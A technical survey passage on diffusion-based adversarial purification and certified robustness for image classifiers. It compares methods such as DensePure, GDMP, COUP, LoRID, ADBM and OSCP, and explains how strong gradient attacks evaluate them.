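That approach helps much less when the noise is heavy. Li and colleagues used FID, a distance between two sets of images that is near zero when the sets look alike, to compare purified CIFAR-10 images with clean ones. Fine-tuning reduced the FID from 60.3 to 20.5 at σ = 0.25, but only from 350.3 to 338.1 at σ = 1.0. In theory a consistency model returns realistic images at any noise level, but the trained one evidently did not.

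### Two competing errors: unreadable blur and wrong detail

These results make sense if extra steps reduce errors caused by blur but add errors caused by detail from the wrong class. The best number of steps depends on which kind of error is more common for a given classifier and noise level.

The 70/30 example supports this reading. A classifier that could interpret the posterior mean perfectly would be right 70% of the time after one call, while DensePure would use 400 calls to reach 69.8%. DensePure's advantage in practice must therefore come largely from the classifier's difficulty with blurred images.

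In DensePure's own results, the gain was also smaller for a classifier pretrained on more data. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, accuracy at radius 0 rose from 73% to 81% for a Wide-ResNet, but only from 77% to 80% for the more heavily pretrained BEiT.

Fine-tuning the classifier addresses the blur problem directly. At σ = 0.5, Carlini and colleagues raised the Wide-ResNet's clean accuracy under randomized smoothing from 65.8% to 74.5% by training it on one-step images. This 8.7-point gain nearly matches the 9.0 points from the deterministic sampler in the table above, although the two tests measure clean accuracy differently. Fine-tuning requires some extra training but adds no calls when the defence is in use.

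*DiffSmooth* (2023) describes another way to reduce the compute used for denoising. It calls the diffusion model once, adds fresh noise to several copies of the denoised image, and averages the classifier's predictions on them. Running the classifier repeatedly takes much less compute than repeating the reverse process, but the classifier must already tolerate noise. The added noise had to be close to the original σ for a classifier trained simply on noisy images, while about half of σ worked best for an adversarially trained one.

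*DiffSmooth* reports higher certified accuracy than all its baselines at every radius. All the copies in its vote come from the same denoised picture, so the vote cannot show that the noisy image was ambiguous. It mainly reduces the effect of small imperfections in that picture on the classifier. Shpilevskiy and colleagues object that the method relies on stronger assumptions than standard randomized smoothing. But its published certification algorithm treats the denoiser and local vote together as one classifier and applies the usual radius formula, which is sound for any classifier.

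### Varying the noise level instead of the number of steps

Jeong and Shin's multi-scale smoothing, the cascade described earlier, calls the denoiser once for each noisy copy and moves to a lower σ whenever no label gets more than half the votes.

Jeong and Shin divide a smoothed classifier's errors into over-smoothing, where the noise has hidden so much of the image that no label gets a majority, and over-confidence, where a wrong label gets one. On CIFAR-10 at a fixed σ of 1.0, one-step denoising made over-smoothing errors on 43.8% of images and over-confident errors on 7.6%. A cascade through σ = 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 cut over-smoothing errors to 5.0% but raised over-confident errors to 14.5%. Some images with no majority label at high noise got a correct one at a lower level, but others got a wrong one.

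An inner vote cannot correct a confident error if the denoiser is biased towards the wrong class. Fine-tuning the denoiser, as described earlier, reduced these errors to 11.4%.

The certificate has to cover every noise level that the cascade has tried. Suppose it stops at level k with label A, whose share of the votes is p. The certified radius is the smallest of

σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p) and, for every higher noise level j and every other label c, σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − p_{j,c})

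where p_{j,c} is the share of c at level j. In practice the defender uses confidence bounds for all these shares. If the cascade stops at σ = 0.25 with 99% of the votes for A, that level alone would give a radius of 0.58. But if a wrong label had 40% of the votes at σ = 1.0, a perturbation of length 0.25 might push it past half and stop the cascade there. The certified radius is then only 0.25.

This restriction makes the cascade a poor choice against perturbations known to be small. On ImageNet, one-step denoising at a fixed σ of 0.25 had 78.8% clean accuracy and certified 61.4% of images at radius 0.5. The cascade with a fine-tuned denoiser had 72.5% clean accuracy and certified 44.0% at the same radius, although it also certified some images at radius 2.0, which the lower noise level could not. Most of its gain in clean accuracy over a fixed σ of 1.0 came from the cascade itself, which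 reached 69.0% without fine-tuning.

### Letting the diffusion model classify outright

If the denoiser can end up determining the class, a defender could use it as the classifier. A diffusion classifier uses a model that takes a class label as an extra input. It adds noise to the image at many timesteps, uses the model to estimate the clean image under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest weighted error. The errors give a bound on how probable the image is under each class, so this approximates Bayes' rule with all classes equally likely.

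Chen and colleagues proved that such a classifier changes only gradually with its input, which gives a certificate without randomized smoothing. But that certificate can never exceed a radius of about 0.39, and the average was 0.156. To certify larger radii, they adapted the method to noisy inputs:

1. Estimate the clean image from the noisy copy in one call, without a class label.
2. Add further noise to the noisy copy, to reach a range of higher timesteps.
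3. At each of these timesteps, estimate the clean image again under every class label.
4. Choose the label whose estimates are closest to the one from stage 1.

The method scores every class instead of generating an image of one, so it avoids the random drop from 70% to 58% in the earlier example. With 1,000 timesteps, it reached 91.2% clean accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The table compares its certified accuracy with the figures from Xiao and colleagues.

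| Radius | One step | DensePure | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 56.2% | 64.6% | 70.7% |
| 0.75 | 41.6% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| 1.0 | 31.0% | 37.4% | 38.2% |

The diffusion classifier used 10,000 noisy copies per image, against 100,000 for the other two defences, which put it at a disadvantage at the larger radii. It also used no training data beyond CIFAR-10, while the ViT in the others was pretrained on a larger dataset.

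Chen and colleagues also tried denoising the image first and then applying an ordinary diffusion classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 68.8%, compared with 80.7% for the direct method with 100 timesteps. This result is consistent with the argument that denoising discards evidence about the class.

The amount of computation grows with the number of classes. With ten classes and 100 timesteps, each noisy copy takes about 1,000 calls, so 10,000 copies take about ten million. DensePure takes about 40 million calls for its 100,000 copies. (The paper's printed totals are ten times as large for both methods, but the ratio is the same.) For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Chen and colleagues discard unlikely classes early, which reduces the time per image from about 35 days to 28 hours on one graphics card.

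On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, their method certified 46.3% at radius 0.25 and 32.8% at radius 1.0, compared with 18.6% for DensePure at radius 1.0. But its best clean accuracy was 54.4%, while DensePure reached 84.0% on full-size images with BEiT. A defender with a strong classifier for large images would lose much of that accuracy by switching to their method.

### Selecting a method

A defender can test which error matters more by denoising the same noisy images in four ways: one call to the denoiser, a deterministic sampler, one stochastic run, and a vote over several stochastic runs. If the deterministic sampler and the vote both beat one call, blur is probably causing many of the classifier's errors. If a single stochastic run does much worse than the vote, the noise has left the class uncertain and stochastic sampling needs a vote. If all four do badly, the noise level is probably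 too high for any number of calls to help.

The table below applies to clean and certified accuracy, with σ on the 0-to-1 scale and calls counted per noisy copy. No step count is safe in general, because the best choice depends on the noise level and the classifier, and a different sampler may work better against an adaptive attack.

| Situation | Sampler | Inner vote | Calls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
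| σ up to 0.25, classifier copes well with blur | One step | None | 1 | 18 deterministic steps added only 1.2 points for a ViT |
| Classifier can be fine-tuned | One step, with fine-tuning on its output | None | 1 | Wide-ResNet gained 8.7 points at σ = 0.5 |
| σ of 0.5 or more, fixed classifier that copes badly with blur | Deterministic, 18 steps | None | 35 | Wide-ResNet gained 9 to 18 points in clean accuracy; no certified result |
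| Large certified radius, ample compute | Stochastic, 10 steps | 40 runs | 400 | 7 to 11 points more at radii 1.0 to 2.0 on ImageNet |
| Large certified radius, limited compute | Stochastic, 2 steps | 10 runs | 20 | Beat one step with two ResNets |
| Compute for only one stochastic run | One step instead | None | 1 | A single multi-step run lost 4.4 points at σ = 1.0 |
| Size of perturbation unknown | One step at several noise levels | None | 1 per level | Covers large radii, but loses accuracy at small ones |
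| Few classes, class-conditional diffusion model available | Diffusion classifier | None | About 1,000 or more | Best CIFAR-10 results at radii up to 1.0 in the comparison above |

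## Keeping the purified image close to the input

Changing the number of steps can limit how much of the image a purifier replaces, and so can changing the denoising itself to keep its output close to the input. However, the input contains the attack as well as the content, so a method that preserves the content may also preserve the attack.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tracked the loss of content during denoising in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024). They took 14 CIFAR-10 images that had defeated a purifier and recorded the classifier's confidence after each denoising step. Confidence in the correct label declined as denoising went on, then collapsed after about 90 steps, and the classifier switched to the attacker's label. They call this a label shift. The experiment illustrates how a failure unfolds, but the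 sample is tiny and contains only failures, so it can't show how often they occur.

### Pulling every step towards the input

GDMP, a guided purifier that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a correction to each reverse step. At timestep t, it makes a copy of the input with that timestep's amount of noise, y_t, and measures the distance D between this copy and the current image, x_t. In the notation used earlier for the standard sampler, the step becomes

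x_{t−1} = a · x̂ + b · x_t + c · fresh noise − s · c² · ∇D(x_t, y_t)

Here ∇D is the direction in which changing x_t increases the distance fastest, and s sets the guidance strength. If D is the squared Euclidean distance, ∇D equals 2(x_t − y_t). Each step then closes a fraction 2sc² of the gap between the current image and the noisy input.

The gap between the purified image and the input includes the adversarial perturbation. If guidance closes 1% of the remaining gap at each of 100 steps, and nothing else changes the image, it restores 63% of the perturbation by the end. For an attack of 8/255, that is about 5/255. The denoiser may remove some of this, but guidance restores part of the perturbation at every step.

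Test results for GDMP depend heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues list 93.50% clean and 76.22% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against an attack that only approximates the purifier's gradient. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a much stronger attack, with 200 iterations and exact gradients averaged over 20 noise draws. Under that attack, GDMP had 93.16% clean and 22.07% robust accuracy, while DiffPure, which has no guidance, had 92.5% and 42.2%. Guidance therefore barely improved clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was about half as high with it.

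### More noise and a blurred target

*NADD* attributes GDMP's weakness to pulling the image too close to the attacked input. Its own method adds much more noise than DiffPure and guides the image towards a region around the input instead of the input itself:

1. Add heavy noise to the input.
2. Choose a target by moving the input a random distance, between κ_min and κ_max, in a random direction. The possible targets form a ring-shaped shell around the input.
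3. At each reverse step, add a little fresh noise and let the sampler compute its next image.
4. Replace that image with a weighted average of itself and the target: (1 − w) · sampler's image + w · target.
5. Reduce w as the noise falls, and set it to zero below a chosen noise level, so that the last steps run without guidance.

The heavy noise would normally make a change of class more likely. The guidance counteracts this while the image is still very noisy, which is when the sampler forms the image's large-scale content.

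The ring does less to exclude the attack than its description suggests. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a random displacement is almost always nearly perpendicular to the attacker's pattern, so the target still contains nearly all of that pattern. The supporting theorem guarantees the minimum distance from the input with a probability of only about 1/(5N) for N steps, or 0.7% for 29 steps. The protection more likely comes from the falling weight and the unguided final steps, which give the sampler a chance to remove any of the pattern that the target reintroduced.

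On ImageNet, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, *NADD* reports 44.23% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, about two points above the best earlier result in its comparison. Purifying an image took 29 steps and 1.08 seconds on an NVIDIA H100. Lee and Kim's defence with eight rounds of noise took 47 seconds on the same hardware.

### Using the classifier as a guide

Zhang and colleagues' remedy for label shifts, which they call COUP, guides the image with the classifier instead of the input. At each step it replaces the diffusion model's score with

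s(x, t) + λ · ∇ log max_y p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the classifier's confidence in label y. The added term moves the image in the direction that makes the classifier more certain of its current first choice, and so away from the boundary between classes. COUP also omits the added noise at the start. It feeds the attacked image straight into the reverse process, as if it were already a noisy image at t*.

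The best results came with λ = 1. With this setting, if all classes are equally common, the sum of the two terms is the score of a diffusion model for a single class. COUP therefore denoises the image as a member of whichever class the classifier currently rates most likely.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a one-dimensional process, an extra push away from the boundary lowers the chance of crossing it. They also ran 100,000 simulations per setting with two overlapping Gaussian classes. Guidance reduced label changes when the classifier was accurate, but strong guidance was unreliable when the classifier had large errors.

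The main objection to the method is that if the classifier already prefers the attacker's label, the guidance pushes the image further into the wrong class, as *NADD* points out. COUP corrected the 14 failures described above, but the attacker had prepared those images against the version without guidance.

In the main test, the attack did include the guidance. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 8/255 and t* = 0.1 (about 100 calls), COUP had 90.04% clean accuracy and 73.05% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. DiffPure had 89.02% and 70.64% with the same classifier. The gain in robust accuracy is 12 images. Both robust figures are probably too high, because the attack used the same approximate gradients as the original DiffPure tests.

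### Several shallow passes instead of one deep one

*LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the output close to the input without guidance. It adds a small amount of noise, denoises the image completely, and repeats this many times. One setting for CIFAR-10 runs 24 of these cycles, each adding noise up to timestep 20, which takes 480 calls to the diffusion model in total.

They compare this with a single pass to timestep 480 and back, which uses the same number of calls. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1, an ideal denoiser has an expected squared error of 1 − α_t per pixel value. On the linear schedule, this error is 0.90 for the single pass and 0.006 for a pass to timestep 20, so the errors from 24 of the shorter passes add up to 0.14.

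In general, their theorem limits the error of L loops, each to timestep t/L, to

L · (E(t/L) + δ(t/L)) + ‖perturbation‖

where E is the ideal denoiser's error and δ is the extra error of the trained network. Each loop repeats the network's error, so loops help only if the network is accurate at low noise. The full size of the perturbation also remains in the bound, as in DiffPure's theorem, so the bound does not show that the loops remove an attack.

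The proof also has a gap. It uses the triangle inequality to add the loops' errors as lengths, but then inserts squared errors. With lengths throughout, the limit would be 24 × √0.006 ≈ 1.9 for the loops and √0.90 ≈ 0.95 for the single pass, so the bound would no longer favour the loops. The figure of 0.14 is reasonable if errors in different loops are unrelated, because their squares then add up.

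Even then, most of the advantage comes from adding less noise. The linear schedule adds noise slowly at first, so 24 loops to timestep 20 add far less than one pass to timestep 480. For Gaussian data, an ideal stochastic sampler returns an image whose correlation with the original is exactly α_t, and each further loop multiplies the correlation by α_t again. After 24 loops it is 0.994²⁴ ≈ 0.87, the same as after one pass to timestep 115, but the loops take four times as many calls.

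Photographs are not Gaussian, and the loops have an advantage when classes are separate. In the earlier example where the data are only +1 or −1, one pass to timestep 115 has σ = 0.39 and turns one value into the other in roughly 0.5% to 1% of runs. Each shallow loop has σ = 0.08, which makes such a change practically impossible, and every loop starts again from a clean value. Many small disturbances can therefore alter detail without hiding the class. The lighter noise also helps an attack, because it hides less of the perturbation in each loop.

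Some versions of LoRID first compress the image with a Tucker decomposition, which represents overlapping patches by a limited number of shared patterns and discards detail those patterns don't capture. This helped only against large perturbations. When the attacker ignored the purifier, compression raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.87% to 78.04% at 32/255 but made almost no difference at 8/255.

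Zollicoffer and colleagues report 84.20% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 24 loops to timestep 20. Robust accuracy for that setting, against AutoAttack with knowledge of the purifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255, is 59.14% in one table and 54.14% in another. DiffPure's clean accuracy in the same comparison is 89.02%, so here the loops lost more content than one deeper pass. On ImageNet, 30 loops to timestep 5 (150 calls) gave 73.98% clean accuracy and 56.54% robust accuracy at 4/255. The attacker's gradients in that test came from a shortened version of the purifier, and Zollicoffer and colleagues call the attack AutoAttack in one place and projected gradient descent (PGD) in another.

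Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the settings for depth and number of loops with the highest clean accuracy gave less protection, so clean accuracy alone is not a good basis for choosing them when using this method.

### Training the path from attacked to clean images

All the methods so far use a diffusion model trained without adversarial examples. ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model, fine-tunes such a model to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones, so that it removes the perturbation along with the noise.

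To connect the two, Li and colleagues construct training images in which the perturbation fades as the noise does. With T as the starting timestep, x as the clean image and δ as the perturbation, the training image at timestep t is

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise + k_t · δ, where k_t = α_T (1 − α_t) / (√α_t (1 − α_T))

At t = T, k_t equals √α_T, so the image is exactly what the purifier would receive from an attacker. At t = 0, k_t is zero. With T = 100 on the linear schedule, k_t falls from 0.95 at t = 100 to 0.26 at t = 50.

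The network's target changes too. Instead of the noise alone, it has to predict

noise + k_t / √(1 − α_t) · δ

Subtracting this prediction in the usual way removes both parts. At timestep 100, δ is multiplied by about 2.9 in the target. A change of 8/255 is 0.063 on the model's pixel scale, so it shifts the target by about 0.18, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The network therefore has to detect a pattern much weaker than the noise.

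Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a clean image, a timestep and some noise, and keep all three fixed.
2. Search for a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel the model's one-call estimate of the clean image, using three steps of PGD.
3. Build the training image and target from that perturbation, and update the diffusion model. The classifier stays unchanged.

Fixing the timestep and noise means an attacker doesn't have to average over many random draws. The full method had an average robust accuracy of 53.5% over three kinds of attack, which fell to about 50% when either the fixed timestep and noise or the classifier in step 2 was removed. The extra training took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

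Li and colleagues prove that one call to the denoiser would restore the clean image perfectly if the training error reached zero. The added noise prevents the error from reaching zero, so training can at most bring the estimate closer to the posterior mean for inputs that may contain an attack.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with five calls of a deterministic sampler and the 200-iteration attack described above, ADBM had 91.9% clean and 47.7% robust accuracy, compared with 92.5% and 42.2% for DiffPure. With a single call, robust accuracy was 45.7% for ADBM and 43.0% for DiffPure. ADBM also did better against kinds of perturbation absent from its training. At an l2 limit of 1, for example, its robust accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 60.8% for DiffPure. Repeated runs varied by about two points, so each individual gain is less certain than the overall pattern of ADBM doing better.

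### Distilling many steps into one

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce in one call what a teacher model does in many. Lei, Yam and colleagues apply it to purification in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), with a method called OSCP. OSCP builds on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that denoises a compressed version of the image, called the latent. An encoder produces the latent, and a decoder turns the denoised latent back into pixels.

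The training target comes from consistency models, which jump straight to the end of the deterministic denoising path. Training adds noise and an adversarial perturbation to a clean latent, and the teacher then denoises the result by one short step. The student must produce the same final output from the latents before and after that step. Because this applies to every pair of neighbouring points on the path, the student learns to go from any noise level to the endpoint in one call. A second, smaller loss term penalises the distance between the student's output and the clean latent.

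The student could satisfy these conditions and still invent detail, so OSCP also gives it an outline of the input. A standard edge detector marks the outlines, and ControlNet, an add-on for Stable Diffusion, steers the denoising to match them. An outline keeps much of an object's shape but little of its texture, so it passes on less of the perturbation than GDMP's direct comparison of pixels. The attack can still affect the outline, because the detector works on the attacked image.

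*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) addresses that weakness by detecting edges at several levels of blur. It sets the detection thresholds automatically and gives more weight to the edge maps that best match the brightness changes in the image. It also changes the training images. OSCP scales the perturbation by √(1 − α_t) in training, but the purifier receives it scaled by √α_t. DBLP uses ADBM's formula for k_t, which makes the two scales match at the starting timestep.

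The edge maps improve the image's resemblance to the original more than they improve robust accuracy. In DBLP, robust accuracy was 74.2% without edges, 74.8% with a single edge map and 75.6% with several. The measured perceptual difference from the original fell from 0.139 to 0.101. In OSCP's comparison on 500 images, an ordinary distilled model with neither edges nor adversarial training had 72.4% robust accuracy, and the complete method had 75.0%.

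The gain in speed is much larger. OSCP purified an ImageNet picture in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for DiffPure from timestep 150 on the same graphics card. OSCP's time does not depend on t* because it always calls the model once. In their own set-up, Huang and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds for DBLP, 0.8 for OSCP and 25 for DiffPure.

On ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, OSCP had 77.63% clean accuracy and 74.19% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. DBLP reports 78.0% and 74.8%. These attacks appear to target the classifier alone, because DiffPure scores 73.02% in OSCP's test but scored 40.93% when Nie and colleagues included the purifier in the attack. DBLP's comparison table also mixes results from several attacks, so DBLP's large lead over some older defences is not meaningful.

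Both papers also used Diff-PGD, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, with ten iterations and a limit of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet for four classifiers.

| Purifier | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 53.8% | 16.6% | 45.1% | 42.9% |
| OSCP | 59.0% | 34.1% | 53.9% | 49.1% |
| DBLP | 63.0% | 38.2% | 58.3% | 52.4% |

The methods rank in the same order for every classifier, but OSCP started from timestep 250 and DiffPure from timestep 100, so some of OSCP's advantage may come from adding more noise. In a separate test with the ResNet-50, increasing OSCP's starting timestep from 100 to 250 raised robust accuracy against an ordinary PGD attack from 59.4% to 68.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.2% to 76.6%.

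### Which methods leave the diffusion model unchanged

Only some of these methods let a defender use an existing diffusion model as it is.

| Method | Diffusion model | Use of the classifier before labelling | Calls or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | Unchanged | None | One call per timestep in the standard sampler |
| NADD | Unchanged, with a new sampler | None | 29 steps on ImageNet |
| COUP | Unchanged | Guides every step | About 100 calls on CIFAR-10 |
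| LoRID | Unchanged | None | 480 calls on CIFAR-10, 150 on ImageNet |
| ADBM | Fine-tuned on attacked images | Supplies the training attacks | 1 to 5 calls |
| OSCP | Distilled on attacked images | Supplies the training attacks | 1 call |
| DBLP | Distilled on attacked images | Supplies the training attacks | 1 or a few calls |

ADBM, OSCP and DBLP are closer to adversarial training, except that they train the purifier and leave the classifier unchanged. They need labelled images and an attack chosen in advance, but they do not always need retraining for a new classifier. Li and colleagues trained ADBM against one Wide-ResNet, then placed it in front of a smaller Wide-ResNet and a vision transformer. Its robust accuracy with each was close to that of versions trained for those classifiers.

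## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

GDMP, the guided purifier in the previous section, had 76.22% robust accuracy under one attack and 22.07% under a stronger one. Gaps of this size are common with diffusion purifiers, because a weak attack on their long, random calculations makes a weak defence score as high as a strong one.

### Why long purifiers are hard to attack

An attacker who knows the whole defence wants to find out how each pixel affects the final label. This requires the gradient of the classifier's error, which the attacker computes by working backwards through the classifier and then through every denoising step. *DiffAttack* lists three obstacles: the depth of this computation, the memory it takes and the randomness of each run.

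DiffPure's chain contains thousands of network layers. If one component of the gradient shrinks by 5% per step relative to another, after 100 steps it has less than 1% of its original relative size. A few components can therefore become much larger than the rest.

Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's output for use in the backward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of calls to the diffusion model. On a 40 GB graphics card, Lee and Kim could fit 20 calls for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, whereas DiffPure makes 100 and 150. Each run also draws new noise, so the gradient changes and a perturbation that works once may fail the next time.

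A thorough test takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues tested ADBM with an attack that makes 200 updates, each using 20 noise draws. Against a defence with 100 denoising steps, this attack requires 400,000 calls to the diffusion model per image.

### How an evaluator computes the attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic method. Starting from an image x, it repeats

x ← Π(x + a · sign(∇L))

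where L is the classifier's error on the correct label, a is a small step size, and Π moves the result back inside the perturbation limit. Lee and Kim used a step size of 0.007 on the 0-to-1 scale, a little under two of the original 255 colour levels. AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues used on DiffPure, combines four attacks.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) accounts for the purifier's randomness. Before each update, the attacker runs the purifier N times on the same image with different noise and averages the N gradients. The perturbation then has to work for typical noise rather than for one particular sample.

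Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids differentiating the purifier. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if the purifier's output were a copy of its input. This takes little memory, but the gradient contains no information about which patterns the purifier removes.

The adjoint method treats denoising as a continuous process, so the gradient follows its own differential equation. The attacker solves this equation numerically in the opposite direction to denoising, recomputing the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

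Checkpointing is a more reliable way to save memory. The attacker stores only the image at each denoising step, then recomputes the network's internal values for one step at a time during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients if the recomputed steps match the originals.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack and adjoint gradients, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim instead used PGD with 20 noise draws per update. The defence still used 100 calls to purify each image, but they computed the attack's gradients through a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in 20 calls, few enough for ordinary backpropagation to fit in memory.

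The table separates the effects of the two changes, for the same WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Shorter surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Changing the attack alone did not lower the score, and changing the gradients alone lowered it by seven points. Together they lowered it by 24. (PGD also had 200 updates here and AutoAttack 100, in Lee and Kim's runs.)

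Lee and Kim isolated the error in the adjoint method by testing the deterministic version of DiffPure. With ten denoising steps, they could backpropagate through the entire defence without a surrogate. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones, so the adjoint method had missed about half of the successful attacks.

BPDA was weaker still, leaving DiffPure with 81.45% robust accuracy. BPDA can also hide differences between defences. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance, with guidance based on squared pixel error, and with guidance based on structural similarity. All three had robust accuracies between 74% and 76% under BPDA, but 38.44%, 24.06% and 6.88% respectively under an attack using surrogate gradients. The third version also had the highest clean accuracy, so a designer relying on BPDA would have had no reason to avoid it.

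Li and colleagues replaced the surrogate with exact gradients, using checkpointing, and measured 45.83% on WideResNet-70-16. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% on that classifier and Lee and Kim 51.13%, so exact gradients lowered the score by a further five points. Lee and Kim's 46.84% was for a smaller classifier and is not directly comparable.

These results reverse DiffPure's original lead over adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 63.38% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger of their two attacks on that classifier. DiffPure's lowest figure was 46.84%. Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not help either, and at t* = 100 it lowered one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

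Purification still does better than adversarial training against kinds of attack that the training did not cover. Li and colleagues tested four classifiers trained only on l-infinity attacks. Against l2 attacks with a limit of 1, the classifiers had robust accuracies between 27% and 33%, compared with 60.8% for DiffPure.

### The number of steps in the attack and in the defence

Lee and Kim varied the number of denoising calls in three ways at a fixed t*. In one, the attack used five calls, and robust accuracy rose as the defence used more calls. In another, the attack and the defence used the same number of calls, and robust accuracy rose as that number increased from 1 to 20. Extra calls helped the stochastic sampler more than the deterministic one.

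In the third experiment, the defence used every timestep and only the attack varied. Using more calls in the attack made it slightly stronger at t* = 100, but could make it weaker at t* = 200. Very short surrogates produced clearly weak attacks. Against DiffPure, robust accuracy was 62.93% with four calls in the attack, 50.12% with ten and 46.84% with 20.

When the defence uses more denoising steps than the attack, a higher score may come from that mismatch rather than from better protection. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking each version of the defence with exact gradients, at t* = 100 on CIFAR-10.

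| Sampler and accuracy | 1 call | 2 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, robust | 41.41% | 41.02% | 42.16% | 41.02% | 41.21% |
| Deterministic, clean | 91.80% | 91.79% | 92.38% | 92.18% | 93.50% |
| Stochastic, robust | not reported | not reported | 31.25% | 41.02% | 45.83% |
| Stochastic, clean | 17.58% | 29.10% | 68.75% | 84.77% | 90.49% |

With the deterministic sampler, robust accuracy stayed between 41.0% and 42.2% whether the defence used one call or a hundred, a spread that sampling error can explain. Adding more noise had a larger effect. With five deterministic calls, raising t* from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%, but reduced clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

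The stochastic sampler's collapse at low step counts is probably due to its implementation. The standard sampler adds no fresh noise in its last step, so a single call should give the same image as one-step denoising. DiffPure's update adds noise at every step, including the last, so one step from t* = 0.1 would leave fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.46 on the −1-to-1 scale, more than the 0.32 at the start. Li and colleagues treat the two updates as interchangeable, which is reasonable only for short steps. Lee and Kim used the standard formula and measured 44.77% robust accuracy with five stochastic calls.

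The sampler used to compute the attack's gradients also matters, but less. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy was two to three percentage points higher when the attack and the defence used different samplers than when they used the same one.

### DiffAttack: exact gradients and an additional target

*DiffAttack* combined checkpointing with a second objective. Besides raising the classifier's error, the attack pushes the partly denoised images away from the noisy images produced at the same timesteps as noise was added. An intermediate image is fewer steps from the input than the final label is, so the gradients of this objective should be less distorted.

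On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.88% with WideResNet-28-10 and 45.31% with WideResNet-70-16. The drop was smaller at 4/255, where accuracy with WideResNet-70-16 fell from 81.25% to 75.00%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, robust accuracy fell from 40.93% to 28.13%, below the 38.71% that Lee and Kim measured with only 20 updates.

DiffPure kept about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that only query the defence and use no gradients. A purifier can look highly robust in such tests and still fail more than half the time against a gradient attack.

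*DiffAttack* changed both the gradients and the objective, so its main comparison cannot show which change helped. In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu tested the attack with and without the additional objective, using exact gradients both times. On CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over ten purified copies, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% in both cases. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, it was 42.21% with the objective and 32.81% without it. Better gradients therefore explain the improvement, and the additional objective can weaken the attack.

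### What the DiffBreak theorem proves

Purification is often described as a filter that returns any input to the set of natural images, leaving an attacker only the classifier to exploit. Kassis and colleagues prove that an ordinary gradient attack on the whole pipeline works differently. Let x be the attacked input and x̂ the purified image. The probability of a wrong label is

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x̂) · p(x̂ | x) dx̂

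where p(x̂ | x) is the distribution of images that the purifier produces from x. (The paper integrates over the whole denoising path, which leads to the same conclusion.) Once x̂ is fixed, the classifier's answer no longer depends on x. The gradient is therefore

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x̂) · ∇p(x̂ | x) dx̂

The attack can succeed only by making the purifier more likely to produce images that the classifier mislabels. Kassis and colleagues show that averaging backpropagated gradients over many noise draws, as PGD with EOT does, estimates this same quantity, so a standard attack already steers the denoiser toward such images.

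The theorem is worded more strongly than its mathematics supports. It describes the attack as optimising the denoiser's parameters, but the attack changes only the network's input, not its weights. The same formula holds for any random preprocessing in front of a fixed classifier. The formula does not quantify how far an attacker can shift the distribution, and a person may still see the right object in an image that the classifier mislabels.

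In the earlier example with only two clean values, +1 and −1, the denoiser alone determines the class. Suppose the original is +1, the added noise has standard deviation 1, and an ideal stochastic sampler removes it. The output is +1 in 78% of runs. If an attacker lowers the input by 0.5 before the noise is added, that falls to 65%. The classifier makes no mistakes in either case, since it only has to read the sign of a clean value.

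A better classifier cannot fix this kind of failure, because the purifier has already given it a convincing example of the wrong class. An evaluator can look for such failures by having an independent classifier or people label the purified images. If they also choose the wrong class, the attack worked by making the purifier produce an image of that class.

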